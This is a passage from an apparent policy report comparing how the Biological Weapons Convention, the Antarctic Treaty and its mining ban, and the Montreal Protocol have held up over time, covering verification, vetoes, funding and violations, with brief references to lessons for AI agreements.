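Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. He promised only that the United States would not use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, which let it keep a stockpile for retaliation. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the National Security Council order that carried out his decision, required officials to stop grouping chemical and biological weapons together and to call the biological work a research programme.

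American diplomats made the same distinction in the treaty talks. They argued that many countries kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. They said a biological ban did not need to wait until that problem was solved. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both kinds of weapon until March 1971, when it accepted a separate biological ban. The treaty banning chemical weapons, which has extensive inspections, did not enter into force until 1997.

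Governments thus insisted on verification for the weapons they valued but not for weapons many of them considered dispensable. Britain, Canada and Sweden said they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. For these countries and the United States, the convention made an existing policy legally binding. The Soviet leadership valued biological weapons much more highly.

### The Soviet programme

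The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before it signed the BWC in 1972. In the next two years its leaders expanded the effort and set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical business. Biopreparat eventually ran several dozen research and production sites. At its peak in the 1980s, the whole programme employed as many as 60,000 people by some estimates, roughly half of them at Biopreparat. The figures are uncertain, partly because some of these people also did legitimate medical work.

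The first strong public evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Reports from Soviet émigrés reached the West within months. The United States raised the matter in March 1980, while the parties were meeting in Geneva for their first review of the convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible.

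Much better information came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's size. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The experts saw equipment and buildings that made little sense for defensive work, but their Soviet hosts denied having an offensive programme.

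Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, admitted the programme to President George H. W. Bush in early 1992. That April he ordered an end to any work that violated the convention, and in May he publicly blamed the military for the Sverdlovsk deaths. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

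Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States later in 1992 and gave the fullest account of the programme. He said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections might therefore also have helped the United States show that it was obeying the convention, although Soviet leaders had other reasons for wanting the weapons.

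In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s after disputes over access, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Since 2021 the US government has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme. Russia denies this, and outsiders cannot check.

The BWC has been in force for more than 51 years, but it was effectively violated from the start. Parties had until late December 1975 to destroy old stocks, but the ban on developing and producing weapons applied from the first day, when the Soviet programme was already running. An observer in 1988 would have given a very different estimate of how long the parties had complied, because the evidence then was mainly a suspicious outbreak and a Soviet denial.

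### Iraq's programme

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. It made its biological weapons between those dates, when it was not yet a party. Iraq later declared that it had filled about 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs by the time the war began in January 1991.

The ceasefire terms gave UN inspectors much wider powers than any arms control treaty had. The inspectors could go almost anywhere, question scientists and examine records. Iraq still denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors gradually disproved its account, partly with import records showing that Iraq had bought far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use.

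Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. It did not admit loading them into weapons until after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan that August. The inspectors had the main production plant demolished in 1996. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the weapons in 1991, but it had kept too few records for anyone to confirm the numbers.

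Iraq's case partly supports both sides of the argument over inspections. Determined inspectors found the programme without knowing at first where to look, but they needed four years, access that no undefeated country would accept, and some help from a defector.

### The protocol rejected in 2001

The parties first tried to make up for the lack of inspections by exchanging information. In 1986 they agreed to send one another annual reports on activities such as work at high-security laboratories, and they expanded these reports in 1991. Nobody had the authority to check whether a report was true. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while Biopreparat was still making weapons.

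A group of government experts studied possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. In September 1994 the parties created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. By 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and allowed visits to some of these sites and investigations of suspected breaches.

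In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not make it acceptable. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a country determined to cheat, since a weapons laboratory could pass as a legitimate one, and that visits might reveal commercial secrets or details of American defences against biological attack. The Ad Hoc Group could act only by consensus, so the negotiations stopped.

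Supporters replied that the protocol did not need to catch every violation. Compulsory declarations would force a cheating government to hide a site or lie about it, and visits would raise the chance that somebody noticed a discrepancy.

The 1991 visits to Soviet sites partly support both arguments. The visits strengthened suspicions, but the visitors would have known much less about where to go and what to look for without the defectors. The protocol probably would have made a programme on the scale of Biopreparat harder to hide. Its critics had a better case about small programmes, which need few people and little space.

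### The working group and its December 2026 deadline

Verification did not return to formal negotiations for 21 years. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention in seven areas, including compliance and verification. They gave it fifteen meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish by the end of 2025. The group works by consensus, so any one of the 189 parties can block the result.

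The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommended creating another working group rather than an inspection system. The new group would consider compulsory declarations, checks at laboratories and elsewhere, ways to investigate suspected breaches, and a possible permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference earlier. Inspections would therefore be unlikely to begin before the mid-2030s, even if every step succeeded.

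The convention has a small staff. Its support unit had three full-time posts from 2006 and received a fourth for 2023 to 2027. The draft would increase the total to seven.

The group did not adopt its report in December 2025 and continued its work into 2026 (Guthrie, 2025). Guthrie, who has followed BWC meetings for two decades, described the August 2026 session in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Most delegations broadly supported the draft, though Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. The United States questioned references to legally binding verification. On the opening day, several delegations refused to confirm passages they had accepted in private talks.

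By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. The report was further from completion than this figure suggests, because the remaining passages included some of the hardest, and agreement on individual passages lapses if the whole report fails. Delegates had settled most of the list of verification topics for the next group to discuss. The most difficult dispute was over trade. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporters want to keep the final decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also lists this among the deeply contested issues and expresses doubt that the group had made enough progress to finish on time.

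The last five days of talks are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". In his CBW Events report, Guthrie says a few individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. If the talks fail, the convention will remain in force without verification, as it has since 1975.

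### Why parties stay

The favourable view is that the convention built a lasting shared expectation, or norm, that no respectable government has biological weapons. UNODA calls this norm strong. CBW Events points out that the weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit.

The behaviour of violators provides some evidence for this. The Soviet Union went to great trouble to disguise its programme, and Yeltsin promised to end it after admitting it existed. Secrecy also made the weapons less useful, because an arsenal nobody knows about cannot deter an attack. But a government might hide its weapons only to avoid sanctions or to stop rivals from preparing defences, so secrecy does not prove that it respected the norm.

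The less favourable view is that countries stay because membership requires little of them. They admit no inspectors, pay for a tiny staff and may continue defensive research. Most of the 189 parties have probably never wanted biological weapons. The United States rejected the 2001 protocol, which would have required more of members, but remained in the convention. Comparative studies have also linked weak verification to treaties that last longer.

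The American response to Soviet cheating fits this second view. The United States left the INF Treaty over one type of Russian missile, yet it stayed in the BWC after learning of a much larger violation. It could have left on three months' notice, but withdrawal would have freed it to make weapons it had already decided it did not need and given other countries an excuse to leave too. The United States did want to build some of the weapons that the ABM and INF treaties prohibited.

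The convention requires little of its members. That explains why countries stay in it, but is a weaker explanation for why so few seem to have built biological weapons. With no inspections under the convention, a government that wanted the weapons could have stayed in and cheated, as the Soviet Union did. The weapons' low military value probably explains more of this restraint than the convention does, because the United States gave up its own before the convention existed. The norm against the weapons may still have helped, since officials who wanted to start a programme would have had to hide it from their own scientists, legislators and allies.

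The convention is good evidence that countries will keep a ban on a weapon they do not much want, but much weaker evidence that a ban without inspections can restrain a major power that values the weapon. The Soviet Union was such a power, and the convention failed to stop its biological weapons programme for at least seventeen years.

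## The Antarctic Treaty since 1959

Seven of the countries that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty had claimed parts of the continent before 1959, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own.

All nine governments signed the treaty, along with Belgium, Japan and South Africa. There has been no publicly known breach on the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

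### The bargain of 1959

Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapon tests, and Article V bans all nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Armed forces may still support research and other peaceful work, according to the UK Foreign Office's copy of the treaty. But a government must tell the other parties before it sends military personnel or equipment.

The Antarctic Treaty's inspection rules are broader than those of the INF Treaty, which let inspectors visit only listed sites. Each country with a vote at Antarctic Treaty meetings can send observers anywhere in Antarctica at any time. Observers may enter any station and board ships and aircraft loading or unloading there.

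Article IV sets the territorial claims aside without settling them. Joining the treaty does not weaken a country's claim or oblige the other parties to recognise it. Nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. If Argentina builds a station on land that Britain also claims, the station does not strengthen Argentina's legal case, so Britain has less reason to build one in response. The article also protects the "basis of claim" that the United States and Russia maintain (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020).

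This arrangement gives the claimants a reason to keep the treaty, because the old disputes would reopen without it. Argentina and Britain both remained parties after fighting a war in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, which lie outside the treaty area. But governments might not rely on Article IV completely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica* says some scientists and others believe that research stations also give a country a geopolitical presence.

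### From regulated mining to a ban

The 1959 treaty does not mention mining. If a company had found oil, Article IV would not have settled which government could license the drilling. The parties spent six years negotiating rules, and in June 1988 they adopted a minerals convention that would have allowed mining under environmental controls.

Nineteen states signed the convention and none ratified it, according to New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, which keeps the convention's official records. It could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim joined, so Australia could block it alone. On 22 May 1989 Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced that Australia would not sign and would seek a mining ban instead. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined the campaign that August, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. Two oil spills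 earlier that year, from the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska and the *Bahía Paraíso* in Antarctica, had strengthened the environmental case.

Australia's partners were angry because it had gone along with the convention during the negotiations. They still agreed on a replacement within a year of starting formal talks in November 1990. The United States held out longest. It forced the postponement of a June 1991 signing ceremony that the other 25 voting members were ready to attend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*. A British minister told Parliament that the United States wanted more time to consider how the parties could amend the ban (Hansard, 1991). President George H. W. Bush announced on 3 July that the United States would sign.

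The parties adopted the Madrid Protocol on 4 October 1991. Article 7 prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The protocol entered into force on 14 January 1998, after all 26 countries with voting rights in 1991 had ratified it.

### What the protocol allows from 2048

The mining ban has no expiry date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. The mistake may go back to the negotiations, since the Los Angeles Times was already describing a "55-year ban" in June 1991. President Bush called the ban "indefinite" when he sent the protocol to the Senate in February 1992 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992).

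From 14 January 2048, any country with a vote at treaty meetings may call a conference to review the protocol, but none is required to. The table compares this route with the one already available, using the text in the Centre for International Law's *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991).

| Requirement for lifting the ban | Ordinary amendment, possible at any time | Review conference, possible from 2048 |
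|---|---|---|
| Adoption | All voting countries, currently 29 | A majority of the protocol's parties, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had votes in 1991 |
| Ratification | All voting countries | Three-quarters of voting countries, including all 26 from 1991 |

An amendment proposed at a review conference must also include a binding legal system for deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. That system must protect the interests of all the states covered by Article IV, including those that claim territory and those that reject the claims.

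The review route is only slightly easier than the present one. A majority of all the parties could adopt an amendment if it included 20 of the original 26, but any one of the 26 could stop it from taking effect by refusing to ratify it. Only the three countries that gained votes after 1991 would lose their veto, so Australia, China, Russia and the United States would all keep theirs.

The only way around the veto is to leave the protocol. Any party may give two years' notice to leave if a review conference adopts an amendment lifting the ban and the amendment has not entered into force within three years. Even if a conference adopted one in January 2048, no party could leave this way before 2053. A country that left would still be bound by the 1959 treaty, which does not ban mining. This exit probably helped satisfy the Americans in 1991, but it is useful only to a government that has already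 persuaded most of the others to vote for mining.

In 2016 the voting countries adopted a resolution declaring their firm commitment to the ban (Australian Antarctic Program, *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, 2016). It is useful evidence of their policy at the time but weak evidence of what their successors will want in 2048.

### Vetoes over fishing, wildlife and tourism

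The treaty meetings decide by consensus, which has become harder to reach. At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, an overwhelming majority wanted special protection for emperor penguins, but China and Russia opposed it, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026). The meeting also failed to agree on giving votes to Canada, Belarus and Türkiye. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) reports that Ukraine has blocked Belarus, while China and Russia have blocked Canada. The parties still agree on smaller matters. The same meeting created two new specially protected areas and revised the plans for thirteen others, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026).

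A separate commission manages fishing in the Southern Ocean, also by consensus. Its members committed in 2009 to a system of marine protected areas but have created only two. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that the meeting that ended in autumn 2026 was the tenth in a row to produce no new ones. Russia and China vetoed the proposals in 2025, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs* (2025). China now seems to have proposed its own protected area (Walters, 2026, *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*).

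A veto can also end an existing limit. A conservation measure for krill, the small crustaceans that many Antarctic animals eat, lapsed after China and Russia blocked its renewal. Several governments complained in 2025 that this had led to the region's highest krill catch in decades. The veto puts temporary limits like this one at risk because they need consensus to continue. It helps preserve permanent limits such as the mining ban, which stays in force unless governments agree to lift it.

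Tourism has outgrown the rules too. About 8,000 tourists a year visited Antarctica in the mid-1990s, compared with more than 120,000 in the 2023–24 season, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The Hiroshima meeting urged governments to share information and left a broader set of rules to further talks. *Antarctic Tourism After ATCM 48* (Hong, 2026) concludes that the meeting produced no finished system of regulation.

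Governments can regulate their own tourists without waiting for consensus. In November 2026 China passed an Antarctic law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers anyone who sets out from China. It bans disturbing wildlife and leaving rubbish, and sets fines of up to 300,000 yuan for serious offences against historic sites. National laws help, but tour operators could still favour countries with looser ones.

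### New stations and seismic surveys

China opened its Qinling station in 2024 with room for 120 people, according to CSIS's *What Can the United States Do*. The Soufan Center (2026) cites warnings that the station's satellite equipment could also collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand. The treaty allows satellite equipment for research, so finding an antenna during an inspection does not by itself prove a breach.

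American officials visited the Qinling site unannounced in 2020, four years before the station opened, according to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*. In January 2026 another American team made a surprise inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, according to Polar Journal. The parties welcomed the team's report at Hiroshima. The United States had seemed less engaged the year before, when it registered late for the annual meeting and contributed little, according to Daily Maverick (2025).

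Russian ships have carried out seismic surveys off Antarctica, which can locate rock that may hold oil and gas. Russia describes this work as scientific research, which the mining ban permits. The same measurements could serve a geologist or an oil company, so the purpose is hard to establish from the survey alone. Whether Russia publishes the results is one clue, because Article III of the 1959 treaty says parties should make scientific results freely available where feasible, while an oil company would normally want to keep them secret.

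### Why the restraint has lasted

The simplest explanation is that the parties gave up little that was valuable at the time. In June 1991 nobody was mining Antarctica, and geologists could only speculate about what was there, according to Reuters' *U.S. Unlikely to Agree to Antarctic Mining Ban*. Krill, by contrast, is valuable now, and many of the same governments have struggled to limit the catch. The comparison is imperfect because the fishing rules were always meant to manage an industry, not ban one, but it fits the view that Antarctic restraint is strongest where there is the least money to be made.

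It also helped that the parties banned mining before any had begun. The ban closed no mines, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty required navies to scrap ships they had already paid for. The parties could therefore go from agreeing to regulate mining to banning it completely in a little over three years. This advantage of acting early is the main reason the case matters for the timing of limits on AI.

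Early agreement is hard to separate from low value, because people seldom invest heavily in an activity that looks unprofitable. Agreeing early also leaves the promise largely untested, since a government that gives up nothing by accepting a ban has not shown that it will keep the ban when that means giving up a great deal.

Antarctica is also easy to watch. A military base or mine would need ships, fuel, housing and long construction in a place with few other buildings. Governments have not needed to inspect often. The United States carried out its fifteenth inspection in 2020, its first since 2012, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*. That is about one every four years since the treaty took effect. Easy observation probably explains good compliance better than it explains the treaty's long legal life, because the BWC has lasted for decades without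 inspections.

The voting rules may also have helped. Only half of the parties have a vote, according to the *Overview and key outcomes of the 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. A country that joins later must carry out substantial research in Antarctica to get one. This kept early decisions among a small group with a practical interest in the continent and gave newcomers such as China, which gained its vote in 1985, a reason to work within the system.

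The research requirement for voting is fairly weak, since Daily Maverick reports that there is no agreed measure of how much research is enough and no legal duty to keep doing it. However, the treaty's text appears to let countries that joined later vote only while they continue their research. Each new voting member also adds a veto. This rule may have made the original agreement easier to protect but harder to update.

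### If mining became profitable

A large and profitable mineral discovery would immediately remove the first explanation. According to OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), China's main economic interest is now marine life, but it may turn to minerals after 2048. The benefit of having agreed early would fade more slowly because the ban would still be the legal starting point. But companies that had paid for exploration would have a reason to lobby against it.

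Mining would also put pressure on Article IV. Governments can run research stations in Antarctica without deciding who owns the land, but a mining company needs someone to grant it secure rights, and several governments might want the royalties. Countries with claims would then have more reason to press them. Uncertainty over ownership could also discourage mining, because few companies would spend billions on a disputed site.

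Violations would still be easy to detect, since nobody could hide a working mine and the ships that served it. But detecting a violation does not force a powerful country to stop, as the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile showed. The voting rules would also stay the same, so any of the 26 original countries could still keep the ban in place for the others.

A formal repeal therefore looks unlikely even if minerals become valuable. A major power is more likely to stretch the research exemption, first by surveying for deposits and then by drilling test wells that it calls scientific. The other parties would probably see what was happening but would have to decide whether stopping it was worth a confrontation.

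## The Montreal Protocol since 1987

Unlike the Antarctic mining ban, the Montreal Protocol had to shut down an existing industry. In the late 1980s chemical companies made about a million tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) a year for refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, before ultraviolet light breaks them apart. The chlorine they release destroys ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

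### The Vienna Convention and the first limits

Governments first adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in March 1985. It committed them to study the ozone layer and share data, and set out a procedure for agreeing on binding limits later, but it did not restrict any chemical. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but measurements had not yet shown clear damage. Two months after the convention was adopted, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, a loss that soon became known as the ozone hole.

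The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Some proposals for AI agreements copy this sequence, with a general convention first and a protocol with limits later. Industrial countries had to freeze their CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and halve them from 1998. They also had to freeze halons, gases used to fight fires. The protocol could take effect only after it had been joined by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. A government that ratified early therefore knew that most of its competitors would face the same limits.

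### How the limits tightened

The protocol limits how much each country produces and consumes, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Each chemical is weighted by the harm it does to ozone. CFC-11, a common ingredient of foam, has a weight of 1, while CFC-115 has a weight of 0.6. A country that gave up 100 tonnes of CFC-11 could therefore use about 167 tonnes of CFC-115 under the same limit. This let each country make its first cuts wherever alternatives were cheapest.

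The parties soon replaced the original target with a complete phase-out.

| Meeting | Cut in the original CFCs | Deadline for industrial countries | Deadline for developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% | 1998 | Ten years later |
| London, 1990 | 100% | 2000 | 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% | 1996 | 2010 |

The parties did this through adjustments, which are changes to the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries voting. The new limit binds every party six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. The parties have always reached consensus, but because a vote is possible, one country cannot block a change as it can at Antarctic meetings.

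Adjustments made it harder for a government to stay in the protocol while refusing its later limits. A government that disliked a new deadline would have had to leave the whole protocol, on a year's notice, and give up the benefits of membership. This could have driven some countries out, but none has left. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

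### Trade rules, extra time and money

From 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the protocol. Later rules banned exports to those countries and restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that had not joined could escape the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the protocol's limits. The trade rules discouraged companies from moving factories to countries without such limits.

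These rules became more powerful as membership grew. At first, a country that refused to join could still trade these chemicals with the many other countries outside the treaty. Once nearly every country had joined, one that left would have lost most of its suppliers and customers for them.

Developing countries got ten more years to meet the original limits. To qualify, a country had to consume less than 0.3 kg of controlled substances per person a year when the protocol took effect there, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Companies in these countries could wait while companies elsewhere developed replacements and made them cheaper. Extra time alone had not persuaded China or India to join by early 1990.

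The London meeting that year created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the added cost of switching to other chemicals, such as the cost of new equipment at a refrigerator factory. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's article *Expanding the Watch*. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund gave developing countries a financial reason to stay, because a country that left would lose its grants.

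That reason depends on the donors' willingness to pay. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million was new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. During the negotiations, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the protocol's technical advisers had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The agreed sum covers 41% to 57% of that estimate. The Secretariat calls it adequate, but if the estimate was right, some projects will probably have to be scaled back or delayed.

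### Help for countries that miss deadlines

A government that expects to miss a deadline can report the problem to a committee of other parties, which recommends a plan for getting back on schedule. The parties can also restrict a country's trade or suspend its privileges under the protocol, but they usually try assistance first.

Russia tested this arrangement in 1995, when it told the other parties that it would not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties pressed it for a timetable and restricted its CFC exports. Several governments and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, helped pay for the phase-out. Russia stayed in the protocol and closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000, almost five years late. The promise of help gave governments a reason to admit a problem, which the arms treaties seldom did.

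### The scientific and technical panels

The parties must review the evidence at least every four years. One panel assesses the ozone layer and another assesses the effects of its loss on people and the environment. A third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, studies what alternatives exist and how much they cost. Many of its experts come from the industries that use the chemicals.

The regular reviews made it easier for governments to accept limits before they knew everything. They could set a first target, see which replacements worked, and then decide whether a faster phase-out was affordable. The technical panel also helps them judge requests for exemptions, so they don't have to rely on a company's claim that it has no alternative. Its advice still matters. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) shows delegates discussing new gases for asthma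 inhalers and the continued use of halon in aircraft.

### Effects on the ozone layer

By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Secretariat. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly because CFCs can stay in it for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third from its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole.

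The 2022 UN ozone assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by these dates if policies stayed the same:

- around 2066 over the Antarctic
- by 2045 over the Arctic
- by 2040 over the rest of the world.

In November 2026, the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), said that the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

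The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of how well the treaty works. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues, 2026) explains that air movements in the lower stratosphere are the main cause of changes in total ozone over periods shorter than a year. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. A NASA scientist estimated that it could have been 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

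One gap in the protocol's limits could slow the ozone layer's recovery. The limits exclude chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because in principle none of it escapes, though in practice some does. The 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). According to newer research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade. IISD reported that the parties postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting.

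### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year. That October, after seven years of negotiations, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs. They justified using an ozone treaty for a climate problem by pointing to the Vienna Convention, which also covers climate changes that affect the ozone layer.

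The Kigali Amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019. It allows some HFC use to continue and sets different reduction schedules for different countries, with cuts measured against each country's baseline.

| Countries | Controls begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries | 2019 for most | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| A slower group, including India, Pakistan and several Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

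According to the Secretariat's briefing note, almost all parties have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Researchers expected yearly HFC emissions to almost triple between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment. By the note's estimate, the limits will prevent 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100, but most of that depends on cuts that countries have yet to make.

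By 18 November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica. The other 22 include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Ukraine. The amendment does not restrict trade with countries outside it until 2033, so these countries have had little commercial reason to hurry. The United States ratified in 2022 after the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27. American manufacturers had lobbied for it because they already sold replacements for HFCs.

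### Illegal CFC-11

The protocol required countries to stop producing CFC-11 for ordinary uses by 2010. CFC-11 would keep leaking from old foam and cooling equipment, but scientists expected the leaks to shrink slowly as that equipment disappeared.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as it had before. The team measured the gas in air samples from remote places around the world and calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Other pollutants in samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. Governments had reported almost no production, so somebody was probably making the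 gas without reporting it.

That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. They used it because it was cheaper and worked well.

In the second *Nature* study, published in May 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China. When CFC-11 levels rose at a station, the team used computer models of the winds to work out where the air had come from. They estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The source of the rest remained unclear, partly because many regions had no station close enough to detect emissions.

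China's government inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. Two further studies in 2021 found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level in 2008 to 2012, and that emissions from eastern China had also returned to about their earlier level. Some of the illegal gas is still trapped in foam and will escape over the coming decades. The researchers expected little extra damage to the ozone layer if the decline continued.

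Scientists took about five years to notice the violation, but the extra emissions largely stopped soon after they published their findings. The protocol has no international inspectors to search factories, so detection depended on research stations that existed partly for other purposes. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO warned in September 2026 that the monitoring network was shrinking. At their November meeting, the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them.

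A similar discrepancy is still unresolved for HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas and a by-product of chemical manufacturing. Measurements show higher emissions than countries report. In November the parties encouraged governments to share more data voluntarily and asked for further scientific work.

The protocol lasted about seven years before its first serious violation if Russia's missed deadline counts, and about 24 if the first was the illegal production of CFC-11 in China. Russia admitted its problem in advance, and nobody has shown that the Chinese government planned the illegal production, so neither case was comparable to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. The parties also largely corrected both violations, so treating either as the end of compliance would understate how well the protocol has worked.

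### Treaty design and cheap substitutes

Sceptics argue that the protocol succeeded because CFCs were easy to give up. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and American officials estimated in 1987 that the benefit of preventing skin cancers would far outweigh the cost of further cuts. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in a 1997 study that many countries had reduced their emissions before the protocol required it. On this view, the treaty mainly recorded what governments would have done anyway, as some critics say of the Washington Naval Treaty.

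DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, also stood to gain from international limits because it could expect to sell the replacements, which were more expensive and would be hard for smaller competitors to develop. It supported limits from 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

But those replacements partly resulted from regulation. DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when new American rules seemed unlikely, and expanded it again in 1986 as limits became more likely. A company has little reason to invest in a more expensive gas while its customers can still buy the cheap one. Some of the early cuts that Murdoch and Sandler found may also have been preparations for the treaty, since governments had been negotiating in public for years.

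The illegal use of CFC-11 is also evidence against a purely economic explanation. Decades after the phase-out began, some foam makers still preferred the banned gas because it was cheaper, and without the ban more of them would probably have used it. Halons, by contrast, lacked a full substitute for some uses when the parties ended production for ordinary uses in industrial countries in 1994. The Secretariat says some aviation uses still have no fully viable alternative, and airlines continue to rely on recycled stocks.

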